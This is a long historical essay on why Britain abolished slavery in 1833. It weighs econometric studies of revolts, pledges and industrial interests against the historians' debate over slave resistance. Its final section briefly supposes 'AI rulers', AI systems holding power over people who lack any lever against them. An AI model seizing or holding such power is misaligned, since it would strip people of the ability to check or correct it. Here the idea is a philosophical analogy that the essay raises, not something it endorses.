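Enslaved people also had to provide part of the owners' compensation through their labour. The government planned twelve years of apprenticeship. On 24 July a challenge to these terms failed by only 158 votes to 151, and the next day Stanley set earlier end dates. Field workers would be free in 1840 and everyone else in 1838, about six and four years after slavery formally ended on 1 August 1834. Leon-Ablan writes that Parliament settled on eight years, but his own appendix gives the earlier dates. Howick tried to have those who worked outside the fields freed in August 1834,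 but the Commons refused.

The act covered about 800,000 enslaved people. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct* adds that the act settled a long dispute over whether they were private property or subjects of the king, by confirming Parliament's authority over everyone in the British dominions. But it also compensated their owners as if for property.

### How a revolt could make owners want abolition

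Leon-Ablan's October 2024 draft paper is the most direct attempt to measure how revolts affected votes in Parliament. He starts with the more than 25,000 slave owners, many of whom lived in Britain. Some had inherited a few enslaved people they had never seen, and others were merchants or bankers who had taken over plantations from debtors. By the 1820s their property was hard to sell, because few people in Britain wanted to buy in the Caribbean and, from 1819, the law restricted sales of enslaved people between colonies.

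A revolt made matters worse for owners by destroying buildings and crops, raising the cost of soldiers and making another revolt seem more likely. Suppose an owner expects to earn V by keeping people enslaved, and that abolition would bring him compensation C and apprentice labour worth A. He gains from abolition if C + A is greater than V. A revolt lowers V, but Leon-Ablan finds no sign that it lowered C. Owners in colonies with revolts should therefore have supported compensated abolition sooner than other owners, and pressed their members of Parliament to vote for it.

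This is a version of the compulsion explanation, in which it was enough for enslaved people to make owning them a bad investment, even if they neither threatened Britain's hold on the colonies nor persuaded anyone that slavery was wrong.

A few prominent men seem to fit the argument. The Marquess of Chandos, the Duke of Buckingham's son and chairman of the West India lobby, declared himself an abolitionist early in 1833. He later claimed compensation for 379 enslaved people in Jamaica. Alexander Baring, a banker with West Indian property, sided with the abolitionists in several votes. But Leon-Ablan acknowledges that he can't systematically observe whether owners changed their minds, so this step of the argument rests on a handful of cases.

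### Where the forty-two votes come from

To test the argument, Leon-Ablan compares 192 boroughs in England and Wales. He uses the records of the compensation scheme to find out how many residents of each borough owned people in colonies that had revolts between 1823 and 1832, counting only revolts with at least 1,000 participants. He then estimates this equation:

voteᵢ = α + β × exposureᵢ + γ × controlsᵢ + uᵢ

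Here i stands for a borough. Its vote is 1 if at least one of its members sided with the abolitionists in at least one of seven votes in June and July 1833, and 0 otherwise. Exposure is the logarithm of the number of residents who owned people in the affected colonies. The controls include the total number of owners, earlier petitions, changes in sugar exports, the county, whether the Reform Act created the borough, and whether its member owned enslaved people. The last term, u, covers everything else.

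The estimate of β is 0.137, with a standard error of 0.062. Because exposure is a logarithm, doubling the number of affected owners goes with a rise of about nine and a half percentage points in the chance of an abolitionist vote. The average log exposure works out at about 1.62, or four or five owners per borough. Multiplying 0.137 by 1.62 and by 192 boroughs gives about 42, Leon-Ablan's estimate of the abolitionist votes that revolts added. If he uses the median borough instead of the average, he gets 37.

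The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range for β of about 0.015 to 0.26, or 5 to 80 votes. The central figure is also surprisingly large. Only 89 of the 192 boroughs recorded an abolitionist vote, so it implies that nearly half of those 89 would not have done so without the revolts. Boroughs with two members also had two chances to score a 1. When Leon-Ablan counts individual members instead, β falls to 0.095 and just misses the usual threshold for significance.

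His best evidence comes from within Jamaica. The Baptist War affected four parishes in the north-west, so he counts only ownership there as exposure. The estimate is 0.18, with a standard error of 0.073. Differences between colonies, such as how recently Britain had acquired them, can't easily explain this result, because the comparison includes owners with property elsewhere in Jamaica.

He also looks for boroughs that changed sides. In March 1826 Denman, who had spoken up for John Smith, asked the Commons to condemn the trials of eight enslaved people in Jamaica. Courts there had executed them for planning a revolt, largely on the word of a boy trying to avoid punishment. Among 141 boroughs that existed both before and after reform, those with more affected owners were more likely to move from opposing Denman, or staying away, to voting with the abolitionists in 1833. Following the same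 places over time is the right kind of comparison, but the estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

### Seven votes against the owners' interests

The largest problem is that the seven votes, all of which the abolitionists lost, were over details of the bill. Leon-Ablan has to use such votes because the second reading passed without one, and can include only those for which Hansard listed the members on the losing side.

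| Date in 1833 | What the losing side wanted | What owners would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Wages for apprentices | Unpaid labour |
| 11 June | Compensation of £15 million, not £20 million | £5 million |
| 11 June | No grant of £20 million | The grant as proposed |
| 24 July | A change to the terms of apprenticeship | Some compulsory labour |
| 25 July | No clause setting up apprenticeship | All compulsory labour |
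| 31 July | No fixed sum of £20 million in the bill | A guaranteed amount |
| 31 July | Half the money held back until apprenticeship ended | Prompt payment of £10 million |

Leon-Ablan's theory predicts pressure for abolition on terms that suited owners, but the seven votes he uses measure support for terms that did not suit them. Three of the proposals would have cut the grant or kept it out of the bill, a fourth would have delayed half of it, and the other three would have reduced the labour that came with it. An owner who had decided to take the money would have wanted his MP to vote against all seven.

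He could reply that Buxton and other leading abolitionists backed these amendments, so voting for them shows general sympathy with abolition. That makes the votes a reasonable way to identify abolitionists, but a poor way to identify members who were doing what slave owners asked. Figueroa and Fouka, who use much the same votes, find that members with their own links to slave ownership were about 21 percentage points less likely to vote this way. The obvious next test is whether those with property in Jamaica or Demerara voted differently from those with property in quiet colonies.

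Even if the estimate is right, the forty-two votes also did not pass the act, because the revolts added them to sides that lost. A larger minority may have frightened ministers into better terms, and the near-defeat of 24 July probably did help to shorten apprenticeship. But then the revolts would have helped freed people get a better bargain at the owners' expense, which is almost the reverse of the theory.

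The correlation still needs an explanation. People in towns with many Jamaican proprietors may have heard more about the Baptist War, from letters, returning colonists and speakers on both sides. Events such as Knibb's debate with Borthwick at Bath could have made a colonial revolt a local issue. This would fit the joint explanation, but Leon-Ablan has evidence against it too. If antislavery feeling was stronger in exposed boroughs, one would expect more of them to have candidates who pledged themselves to abolition, but they were no more likely than other boroughs to have such candidates.

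### Prices, and colonies without revolts

The claim that revolts lowered the value of enslaved people rests on Jamaican prices from 1808 to 1827, which Leon-Ablan collected from forced sales of bankrupt estates. Prices dropped suddenly after the Argyle War, a period of secret meetings and unrest in Jamaica in December 1823 and January 1824, and kept falling. The series ends before the Baptist War, the largest revolt, so it can't show how that revolt affected prices just before Parliament voted.

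The earlier fall in prices could have had other causes. The Commons had adopted amelioration only months before the Argyle War, and buyers may have expected more interference from London. Leon-Ablan answers that abolition was still a remote prospect. But a rule against the whip could lower the price of a field worker even if abolition was remote, and in 1825 Parliament all but banned sales between colonies, which made enslaved people harder to sell. Prices from an island without a revolt would help separate these causes, but he has them only for Jamaica.

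Sugar, rum and coffee exports fell after the Argyle War, and their trends changed after the Baptist War. Jamaica's security spending rose sharply during the Baptist War. The revolts therefore probably hurt slave owners, though the rise in spending was temporary and the colony's debt had been growing throughout.

If revolts drove the votes, slave ownership in peaceful colonies should have made little difference. Leon-Ablan tests this separately for each of the five colonies with the most enslaved people.

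| Colony | Large revolt in 1823–32, as he classifies it | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | Yes | 0.149 | 0.061 |
| British Guiana, including Demerara | Yes | 0.186 | 0.087 |
| St Vincent | No | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Antigua | No | 0.077 | 0.083 |
| Barbados | No | 0.055 | 0.076 |

Leon-Ablan emphasises that only the estimates for Jamaica and British Guiana differ significantly from zero. But St Vincent had no large revolt, and its estimate is nearly the same as British Guiana's but less precise. The data therefore give little reason to think that owning people in St Vincent had a different effect from owning people in British Guiana. Even the gap between the estimates for Jamaica and Barbados is about as large as its margin of error, assuming the two estimates are independent.

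Antigua should perhaps not be in the comparison group. Leon-Ablan's appendix lists a revolt there in 1831, when the authorities banned Sunday markets and people responded with widespread unrest and arson. The appendix puts the revolt in the same class as the Argyle War, with thousands of participants, well above his threshold of 1,000.

Leon-Ablan's measure of exposure also matters. When he presented the work in June 2024, he described the most affected places as those whose residents owned more people in colonies with revolts. The October draft mainly counts how many residents were owners. In a simpler comparison that ignores revolts, the number of owners in a borough predicts its vote, but the number of people they owned does not. If falling property values changed votes, the amount of property ought to matter too, though counting owners is defensible because ten worried voters can lobby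 harder than one.

Leon-Ablan tries to rule out hidden differences between colonies by using each colony's ruggedness to predict exposure, on the theory that hills and cover make revolt easier. The result is almost the same, 0.143. This check probably adds little, because Jamaica is both mountainous and by far the largest slave colony, while the Demerara rising took place on a flat coastal plain.

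### What pledges and petitions add

Leon-Ablan's figures also contain strong evidence that pledges influenced votes. When he adds pledges to the equation, electing a pledged member is associated with a rise of about 42 percentage points in the chance of an abolitionist vote. The standard error is about 11 points, so this estimate is much firmer than the one for revolts. Of the 77 members who had pledged, 46 voted with the abolitionists at least once, compared with 64 of the 243 who had not.

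Members who had made a pledge were more than twice as likely to vote with the abolitionists as those who had not. He stresses that most of the members who voted with the abolitionists had made no pledge, and takes this as a sign that economic interest, not a change of ideas, drove them. But most members overall had made no pledge.

Some candidates doubtless pledged because they already opposed slavery, so the pledge did not cause the whole difference. Still, the pledges suggest that public pressure mattered, because boroughs that had sent more petitions were more likely to have a pledged candidate. After allowing for other differences, Leon-Ablan finds that petitions do not directly predict the votes of 1833, and Figueroa and Fouka find the same. The campaign probably had most of its effect before the election, by changing which promises candidates thought they needed to make.

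Adding pledges to the equation raises the estimate for revolts slightly, to 0.159. The connection between exposure and votes is therefore not simply that exposed boroughs elected more pledged abolitionists.

Leon-Ablan also finds that petitions against slavery increased in exposed boroughs after a revolt. Ordinary activists would not have known who owned people in which colony, so he suspects that owners encouraged the petitions, or at least stopped blocking them. He names no case of owners organising a petition for abolition, however, and petitions could have increased without activists knowing who the owners were. Newspapers reported the revolts everywhere, and a town with many colonial connections may have talked about them more.

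### Manufacturers and their values

Figueroa and Fouka ask a broader question, which is why so many people joined the campaign in the first place. They argue that the Industrial Revolution gave money and influence to people who disliked slavery and earned little from it. In their model, a group joins a campaign if

v ≥ y + c / (π₁ − π₀)

where v is how much it values abolition, y is its income from slavery and c is the cost of campaigning. The term π₁ − π₀ is how much the group's support would raise the chance of success. Quakers valued abolition so highly that they joined when success was unlikely. Manufacturers cared less but had growing influence, so their support made more difference. Each new group then made it cheaper for the next to join, which brought in much of the middle class.

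The study places 12,124 antislavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 in about 9,000 parishes. Nobody kept yearly records of industry for each parish, so the study combines the location of coal, or of fifteenth-century water mills, with the growth of national coal use or industrial output. As industry grew, petitions increased about 19 per cent more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none. The gap between parishes with ten old mills and those without any was about 21 per cent. Industrial parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and Catholic rights, but not in favour of slavery, so they were not sending more petitions of every kind.

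A rare surviving petition against the slave trade, from Manchester in 1806, shows who some of these people were. Family historians have matched 281 of its 2,348 signatures to an occupation. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43. They also signed earlier, on page three on average, compared with page five for other known occupations. Organisers may have had prominent men sign first to impress their neighbours, but that would also make manufacturers useful leaders.

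In the Parliament of 1833, members with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely than others to vote with the abolitionists at least once. Allowing for party, religion, education, slave ownership and the character of the constituency reduces the difference to 27 points. Only one of the 25 members with industrial interests had a known link to slave ownership. Because the group was so small, the 27 points amount to about seven members. If manufacturers helped to end slavery, they did so mostly through the campaign outside Parliament.

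The votes fit this theory better than Leon-Ablan's, because a manufacturer who owned no slaves had no reason to want slave owners paid. But the votes can be a misleading guide to members' views on slavery, because some members objected to the cost. Daniel O'Connell and Cobbett both attacked the £20 million as a burden on taxpayers. Figueroa and Fouka call Cobbett a staunch anti-abolitionist, yet under their rule a single vote against the money would count as a vote against slavery. They find that members' views on free trade don't explain the result, but they don't test whether hostility to taxes does.

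Their evidence that values mattered apart from money is weaker. Merchants had far more links to slave ownership than aristocrats did, but aristocrats seem to have supported abolition less. The authors attribute this to aristocrats' more conservative values, but the difference between aristocrats and other members is small enough to be due to chance. They also counted words in nearly 7,800 speeches from 1833 and 1834, using a modern dictionary that sorts moral language into terms for care and fairness and terms for loyalty and authority. Industrialists used more care and fairness terms, even outside debates on slavery. But among speeches in the same debate, the difference falls by almost half and is no longer significant.

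### Owners willing to sell, and a Parliament willing to buy

The two studies can both be right. Industrialisation could have built up the campaign over decades while revolts made some owners readier to settle. Leon-Ablan expects that reform, public opinion and economic change all played a part. But he leaves members' industrial interests out of his equation, and Figueroa and Fouka leave exposure to revolts out of theirs. Since they study many of the same members and votes, putting both factors in one equation would be a useful check on both studies.

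Neither study explains well why the votes came in 1833. Industry grew too gradually to account for that particular year. Revolts happened at specific times, but all seven votes Leon-Ablan studied took place within eight weeks, after the last revolt, so he can't compare Parliament before and after it. The election of 1832 and the campaign's switch to full emancipation in 1830 fit the timing at least as well.

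Falling property values are also only a partial explanation. They gave owners a reason to want a buyout, but taxpayers had no commercial reason to spend £20 million on a bad investment that revolts had made even less attractive. Parliament might have paid to help the owners, many of whom belonged to the same elite as its members, but it could have done that with a loan or lower sugar duties and left slavery in place. Without the public campaign, it is hard to explain why Parliament paid to end slavery.

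According to Leon-Ablan, John Meadowcroft's *Altruism and self-interest in constitutional reform* (2024) argues that self-interest motivated people on both sides of the question, and that public moral argument and private lobbying worked together. The grant of £20 million is an example. Campaigners made slavery a scandal that Parliament had to end, and the West India interest used this to raise the price. Chandos could publicly call himself an abolitionist while protecting his money.

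*Exchanges with and without the sword* (2023), Meadowcroft's earlier critique of the economist James Buchanan, examines what follows from treating politics as an exchange. Buchanan thought that political change should start from the way things are and rest on agreement between everyone affected. The essay argues that this logically gave slave owners a veto over abolition, and that Buchanan could have avoided the problem by recognising a right to leave. The negotiators of 1833 did not give owners a formal veto, but they invited the West India interest to help draft the law. Nobody asked enslaved people what they would accept, and if Leon-Ablan is right, they could influence the price only by revolting.

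### Apprenticeship and after

Under the act, ministers recruited a few hundred special magistrates to settle disputes between freed people and their former owners. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* describes one of them, Thomas Coleman, touring sugar estates in British Guiana from 2 to 4 August 1834 to explain the new rules. Most British supporters of abolition assumed that slavery had made black workers lazy, and the law soon treated their freedom as a crime. In August, people in Coleman's parish stopped work to protest against apprenticeship, and in October the colony hanged a man named Damon as their leader.

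After a new campaign in Britain, the colonies ended apprenticeship for everyone on 1 August 1838, two years before Parliament had planned to free field workers. The owners kept their compensation, although the settlement had also promised them those two years of labour.

Britain also went on paying to suppress other countries' slave trades after 1838, when it no longer had enslaved people in the Caribbean, so fear of revolt in the colonies can't explain this spending. Its navy kept ships off West Africa even during the Crimean War. Some members of Parliament tried to end these patrols because of their cost. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied the votes and found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason members supported the patrols. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that Britain's whole effort against slavery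 and the slave trade cost it about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, including higher sugar prices.

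## Did enslaved people abolish slavery? The historians' dispute

Historians who disagree about who ended slavery are often making different claims. If a revolt caused abolition, rulers would not have freed people without it. If it only hastened abolition, slavery would have ended anyway, but later. If resistance made abolition possible, it was one of several conditions, none of them enough alone. The 1848 revolt in Martinique, for example, hastened freedom there but did not cause it, because the government in Paris had already signed the abolition decree.

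### Resistance as the leading cause

C. L. R. James, a Marxist from Trinidad, searched the libraries of Port of Spain for a decent history of Saint-Domingue and was unhappy with what he found, according to Jacobin's *C. L. R. James, Eric Williams, and the End of Slavery in the Caribbean* (2021). He wrote his own, *The Black Jacobins*, in 1938. In it, he calls Toussaint Louverture and the black population "the decisive factors in the revolution" from the moment Toussaint joined the French in 1794.

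One episode in James's account is good evidence that ordinary fighters wanted freedom. Dieudonné, the leader of some 5,000 maroons, was negotiating with the British, who had money and guns to offer. They could not promise general freedom, even falsely, because their planter allies would have deserted them. Toussaint's envoys read Dieudonné's troops a letter warning that the British were using half of their brothers to put the other half in chains. The men turned on Dieudonné, his deputy arrested him, and 3,000 of them joined Toussaint. James took the story mainly from Toussaint's letters to the French governor, in which Toussaint may have exaggerated his success. But Toussaint did gain the men, and he had little to offer them except freedom.

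James explained abolition as the joint work of enslaved people and the Paris crowd, with the crowd taking the place of an antislavery society. He called one chapter "The San Domingo Masses Begin" and the next "And the Paris Masses Complete". SuperSummary's *The Black Jacobins* notes that he credited the decree of 1794 to the common people of France, who hated what they called the "aristocracy of the skin". The Paris half of this explanation is weaker, since the minutes of the Convention show deputies reacting to Dufay's report rather than to a crowd.

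In *La Révolution de Saint-Domingue ou la conquête de l’égalité de l’épiderme (1789-1804)*, Gauthier credits the insurrection with putting abolition on the agenda, leading to it in the colony in August and September 1793, and then winning over the Convention.

Other historians have extended the claim to slavery everywhere. Richard Hart, a Jamaican lawyer and historian, called his history of resistance *Slaves Who Abolished Slavery*. Hilary Beckles, a historian from Barbados, describes the plots and revolts in the British Caribbean as a single two-hundred-year war. The French historian Nelly Schmidt goes furthest, writing in 2005 that every emancipation act in the French, English, Spanish, Danish and Dutch colonies followed a slave rebellion that "precipitated the decision".

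This view has become common outside universities. UNESCO marks the abolition of the slave trade on 23 August, the anniversary of the rising in Saint-Domingue. *Résister à l'esclavage* (2023), a French teaching pack from the Fondation pour la mémoire de l'esclavage, calls slaves the first opponents of slavery, but adds that some resigned themselves to it or made the best of it. Sudhir Hazareesingh's *Daring to Be Free* (2025) also puts the resistance of the enslaved at the centre of the story, following it from Africa across the Atlantic.

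Enslaved people were almost certainly the first to oppose Atlantic slavery, and they had the most to gain from ending it. But this does not explain why a government agreed to end it in one year and not in another.

### Williams's decline and Drescher's reply

Eric Williams, who studied under James, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery helped to pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution, and that industrial Britain then no longer needed slavery.

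The historian David Brion Davis sets out this second argument in The New York Review of Books. Williams thought the American War of Independence had started a decline from which the British Caribbean never recovered. The planters' soil was exhausted, their debts were heavy and their labour was inefficient. They survived only because Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than theirs, and this protection led them to grow too much sugar. As Britain moved towards free trade, the colonies became a burden, and "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation".

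Williams also gave enslaved people a large part in abolition. International Socialism's *Capitalism and Slavery revisited* even says that he made them central to their own liberation. In his account, the only choice left by 1833 was whether emancipation would come from above or from below. Economic decline had weakened the planters' hold on Parliament, and the threat of revolt meant Parliament could not delay a decision much longer.

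The American historian Seymour Drescher attacked the economic argument in *Econocide* (1977), using the kind of trade statistics Williams had relied on. West Indian trade with Britain grew sharply between the early 1780s and 1800. The islands' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and its long decline began only well after Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Drescher concluded that Britain had acted against its own economic interest.

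David Eltis extended this argument. From 1807 to 1834 the enslaved population fell by 10.8 per cent in Jamaica and by 25.3 per cent in the newer sugar colonies, because planters could no longer import captives. Eltis estimates that an open British slave trade would have brought at least 250,000 more Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1830. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil together until Parliament ended slavery. Some of the decline that Williams noticed therefore resulted from the campaign against slavery and cannot have been its cause.

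Burnard reassessed Williams 75 years after the book came out. He agrees that the American Revolution was a crisis for plantation societies, but thinks it did more economic damage in the American South than in the British Caribbean.

Drescher seems to be right about 1807. 1833 is less clear, because British Guiana was still very profitable while Jamaica was struggling. Davis also points out that neither Drescher nor his supporters explained why so many people at the time believed the West Indies were in decline. If members of Parliament believed it, they may have thought they were giving up less than they were. Drescher acknowledged in *Eric Williams* (1987) that Williams had irreversibly changed how historians look at abolition.

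In *Capitalism and Antislavery*, Drescher argues that popular politics, rather than profit, led Britain to abolish slavery. In 1833 nearly 1.5 million people signed 5,252 petitions for emancipation. One petition, signed by 187,000 women, was a roll almost half a mile long. Signatures for immediate emancipation outnumbered those against it by more than 250 to one. Drescher's later book *Abolition* (2009) describes a movement that successfully challenged slavery when slavery was "at the peak of its dynamism".

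These numbers show how many people wanted abolition but not how they got it. Davis complains that Drescher says nothing specific about how public opinion became law. Mass petitions did not always sway Parliament, which had recently ignored those against giving Catholics equal rights.

### Marques's objections

The Portuguese historian João Pedro Marques made the fullest case against the view that resistance by enslaved people played the leading part in abolition. In *Foram os escravos decisivos na abolição da escravidão?*, a critical review of Schmidt's book, he argued that she had misread the aims of rebels and runaways and undervalued the abolitionists. He then made the case at greater length in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, an essay whose subtitle describes that view as "an overinterpretation".

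He first points out that revolts are as old as slavery, yet Schmidt treats them as attacks on slavery itself only from the sixteenth century onwards. If an uprising in Jamaica was antislavery, he argues, then so were uprisings in the ancient world, and she needs to explain why those did not lead to abolition. If the ancient uprisings were not antislavery, she needs to explain what made the later ones different.

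Marques then objects that Schmidt lumps together revolts, poisonings, escapes, suicides, infanticides and even daily survival, as if everyone had the same aim. The evidence for some of these aims is also poor. Much of what historians know about conspiracies comes from confessions made under torture, and frightened whites probably invented some of the plots.

Marques's third argument is about timing. Schmidt says that revolts preceded the emancipation acts in all these colonies, but Marques replies that in most countries the gap was decades or even centuries. Where revolt and abolition do seem connected, he thinks his opponents have reversed cause and effect. In Barbados, Demerara and Jamaica, the British campaign came first, and news of it helped set off the revolts.

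The record of revolts supports much of this. BnF's *Slave uprisings in french colonies* reports more than a hundred armed rebellions in the Americas and about as many failed conspiracies. Most of the rebellions involved a few dozen people. About fifteen had at least 1,000 participants, and nearly half of those took place in Saint-Domingue between 1791 and 1793. Only a handful of the rebellions have any plausible link to an abolition law.

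Enslaved people always resisted, so resistance can't by itself explain why slavery ended in the nineteenth century and not the seventeenth. But it may still have been necessary, since the British campaign might have failed if the enslaved had seemed content, as planters said they were.

The argument about aims is weaker than it looks. Klooster's *Le décret d'émancipation imaginaire* traces revolts from the mid-seventeenth century to the nineteenth over rumours of a hidden royal decree of freedom. These rebels expected a law to free everyone it covered, some of them more than a century before the British campaign began. A revolt could also bring about abolition without aiming for it, as happened in Saint-Domingue, where the leaders did not ask for it at first.

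Marques is right that the campaign came before the British colonial revolts, but the order doesn't settle much if each contributed to the other. The Demerara rising grew partly out of the campaign and then gave it new material.

### The replies

In *Who Abolished Slavery?*, Drescher and Emmer printed Marques's essay with ten commentaries and his response. David Geggus wrote the commentary on Saint-Domingue, the hardest case for Marques. Geggus has long doubted that the leaders of the 1791 insurrection set out to end slavery, but he thinks slavery would not have ended there without it. He therefore accepts much of what Marques says about motives but rejects his conclusion, at least for this colony.

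BnF similarly attributes abolition there to a military crisis, Sonthonax's abolitionist past and a huge, undefeated insurrection. The insurgents seemed likely to lose only in early 1793, when whites and free people of colour finally joined forces against them, but war with Spain and Britain then saved them. On this view, the revolt made abolition possible and the war determined when it came. The leaders' narrow demands in 1791 had visibly angered their African followers, which suggests that many ordinary insurgents wanted more.

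Beckles called his reply "a misinterpretation", turning Marques's subtitle against him. Their main disagreement is over what counts as antislavery. Beckles includes what enslaved people did to get free, while Marques reserves the word for the belief that nobody should be a slave. James Somersett, whose escape led to an English court ruling in 1772, might not have met Marques's standard on the day he ran away. Both uses are reasonable, but Marques's almost guarantees that people who wrote pamphlets will get the credit for abolition.

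In his own chapter, Drescher compares the war in Saint-Domingue, which killed enormous numbers of people, with later revolts in British colonies, where the rebels killed very few whites and often presented themselves as workers with a grievance. He links this restraint to the antislavery movement in Britain, since rebels who knew they had sympathisers there had a reason not to lose them. If he is right, the rebels deserve some credit for what abolitionists were able to say about them. This fits the joint explanation, even though Drescher usually gives the British public the leading part.

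Two of the other commentaries dealt with resistance that freed people without ending slavery. Eltis and Stanley Engerman wrote about revolts on slave ships. These revolts raised the cost of the trade and so probably reduced the number of captives. Peter Blanchard wrote about enslaved men who joined the armies in South America's wars of independence. Many of these soldiers won their freedom, but slavery lasted into the 1850s in several of the new republics.

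### Historians between the two sides

Michael Craton, in *Testing the Chains* (1982), studied British Caribbean revolts in more detail than anyone before him. He thought the late revolts and the British antislavery campaign strengthened each other, and that the revolts helped convince people in Britain that slavery could not last. He claimed that revolts hastened abolition and influenced the form it took, but not that they would have been enough on their own.

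Blackburn gives revolts more weight. He thinks the ban on the slave trade in 1807 was "in large part a consequence" of the Haitian Revolution. He also argues that the later revolts made slaveholding seem so unsafe that planters became more willing to accept abolition with compensation. Leon-Ablan tried to find this effect in the votes of 1833. Blackburn adds that protests and strikes by apprentices in 1837–38 helped bring full freedom early. But he also thinks that British artisans, domestic servants and Dissenters who hated the ruling class played a large part. He sees emancipation as the result of class struggle on both sides of the Atlantic, much as James did.

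Historians still disagree. In 2026 History Today asked four of them why Britain abolished slavery. James Walvin and Nicholas Radburn, in *Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries*, say very little about revolts. Walvin stresses a growing dislike of cruelty, which also turned people against harsh punishments and blood sports. He mentions the Demerara rising because its suppression came to look like the persecution of fellow Christians. Radburn points to religion, the wish for national renewal after the loss of America, and the growing trade with India, which made the Caribbean less important to the empire.

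The other two contributors to the forum do count revolts as a cause. Gelien Matthews argues that they made British abolitionists more radical and gave them material for persuading Parliament. After the Demerara rising Clarkson wanted to "renew and redouble our exertions". In 1832 the Anti-Slavery Society recorded in its minutes that only Parliament could prevent more bloodshed like that in Jamaica. Matthews also cites Buxton's warning of "a dreadful convulsion", but he gave it in May 1823, three months before the Demerara rising. Abolitionists were already warning of revolt, and new revolts made the warnings more convincing. Matthews shows clearly that revolts changed what abolitionists said. It is harder to show whether this won votes, because Peel and others took the revolt in Jamaica as a reason to go slowly.

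Katie Donington, the fourth contributor, wants historians to stop setting moral and economic explanations against each other. She lists the planters' weaker position, abolitionist pressure and the revolt in Jamaica as contributing causes. Few would object to the list, but it doesn't show which of these causes were necessary for Britain to abolish slavery.

### Comparing revolts with and without a movement

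One way to test these claims is to sort cases by whether there was a large revolt and whether the metropole had an organised antislavery movement.

| | Large revolt | No large revolt shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| **Organised movement** | Demerara 1823: revolt defeated, slavery continues for eleven years. Jamaica 1831–32: revolt defeated, abolition act passed in 1833 | Pennsylvania 1780: gradual emancipation. Puerto Rico 1873: abolition |
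| **No organised movement, or a very weak one** | Jamaica 1760: revolt defeated, slavery continues for 74 years. Berbice 1763: revolt defeated, slavery continues for 71 years. Saint-Domingue 1791: abolition in 1793–94. Danish islands 1848: immediate emancipation | Dutch colonies 1863: abolition |

In 1763, rebels held most of Berbice, then a Dutch colony, for months. Soldiers and Indigenous allies of the Dutch eventually defeated them. According to *The Currency of Freedom* (Smith, 2024), Dutch newspapers presented the rebels as brutal, and the Netherlands had no movement to dispute that portrayal.

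The Danish case, by contrast, is the clearest example of rebels getting what they asked for within days. In July 1848 several thousand enslaved people on St Croix, in the Danish West Indies, gathered at the fort in Frederiksted and demanded their freedom. The governor, Peter von Scholten, declared everyone free without waiting for permission from Copenhagen. Denmark had no mass antislavery movement, but its king had decreed the year before that slavery would end in 1859, so the revolt hastened freedom by eleven years.

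Abolition also happened without a revolt. Pennsylvania passed a law in 1780, and Connecticut and Rhode Island in 1784, to free the future children of enslaved women when those children grew up. History Today's *Anti-Slavery and the French Revolution* calls these measures very cautious and notes that they left plantation slavery untouched. Puerto Rico, which also abolished slavery without a revolt, is a better comparison because it was a sugar colony. Spain had an abolitionist society by the time it ended slavery there, but it was also under pressure from a war in Cuba, where rebels were recruiting enslaved people.

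Neither side's explanation fits the Dutch colonies well. Drescher, whom Smith quotes, found that the Netherlands "failed to generate a major antislavery movement", and no large revolt forced it to abolish slavery in 1863. In his commentary on the Dutch colonies, Pieter Emmer gives resistance little part in the decision. The Dutch seem mainly to have followed their neighbours. Owners petitioned for compensation on the British model and got up to 300 guilders for each enslaved person in Suriname, along with a continued supply of labour. The Surinamese writer Anton de Kom complained in 1934 that the freed people had received no money and no land.

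Smith also describes how the Dutch reacted to revolts elsewhere. Their newspapers called the Demerara rising of 1823 a warning of a "second Saint-Domingue". British abolitionists used the same rising to argue that slavery was dangerous and unjust. In the Netherlands, few besides conservatives discussed slavery, and they cited revolts abroad as a reason to keep it. This is some of the best evidence for the joint explanation, because readers in both countries learned of the rising but only Britain had a movement to make use of it.

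The table suggests that rebels needed either to be too strong to defeat or to have organised sympathisers in the metropole. The authorities could not or would not crush the rebels in Saint-Domingue and on St Croix. They did crush the revolts in Jamaica in 1760 and Berbice in 1763, and nothing changed. Jamaica's rebels lost again in 1832, but this time a movement in Britain took up their cause. The Demerara rising shows that a movement and a revolt together could still achieve little for a decade.

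This pattern doesn't deserve much weight, however, because the seven colonial revolts and abolitions usually compared involve only four decisions to end slavery. One British act covered four of the cases, two in Jamaica and one each in Berbice and Demerara, since Berbice was British by 1833. The other three decisions were the French decree and the Danish and Dutch abolitions. Four decisions are too few to separate the effects of revolt, campaigning, war, money and foreign example, especially when each government was watching the others. When people on St Croix rose, there were free British islands nearby, and France had freed Martinique and Guadeloupe only weeks earlier.

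Small changes in the definitions also change how cases are classified. Enslaved people on Dutch Curaçao staged a large revolt in 1795, 68 years before the Dutch abolished slavery. Counting that revolt would move the Dutch colonies to the other column and Schmidt's rule would hold, but "preceded" would then mean very little. France in 1848 had an antislavery society with little public support, so it could go in either row.

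Studying single cases closely helps more than adding a few to the table. Sonthonax's widening offers in 1793 are strong evidence that the insurgents forced him to act, but no comparable sequence exists for Britain in 1833. Historians have had a similar dispute about Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery. Smith describes how they first credited forward-looking planters for the abolition law of 1888, then from the 1960s gave more credit to the enslaved, and have recently turned back to the fights in parliament.

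## Whether powerless people need a lever, from slavery to AI rulers

Philosophers have used the end of slavery to ask whether argument alone can persuade people to give up power over others. If it can't, those under them need a lever, which means a way to impose a cost on their rulers or withhold something the rulers need. Enslaved people had several levers, most of which worked because owners and governments needed them. People under AI rulers might have none. (AI rulers are AI systems that hold power over people, or a few people who hold it through AI and need no one else's cooperation.)

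### Why Anderson distrusts argument

In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson starts from the premise that the rules of right and wrong are rules that everyone living under them could accept. Nobody can discover what other people will accept just by thinking, so finding the right rules depends partly on observation.

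Her other main premise is that people who can enforce what they want have great trouble telling it apart from what is right. Usually without noticing, they distort the facts or the principles in ways that make their duties seem lighter.

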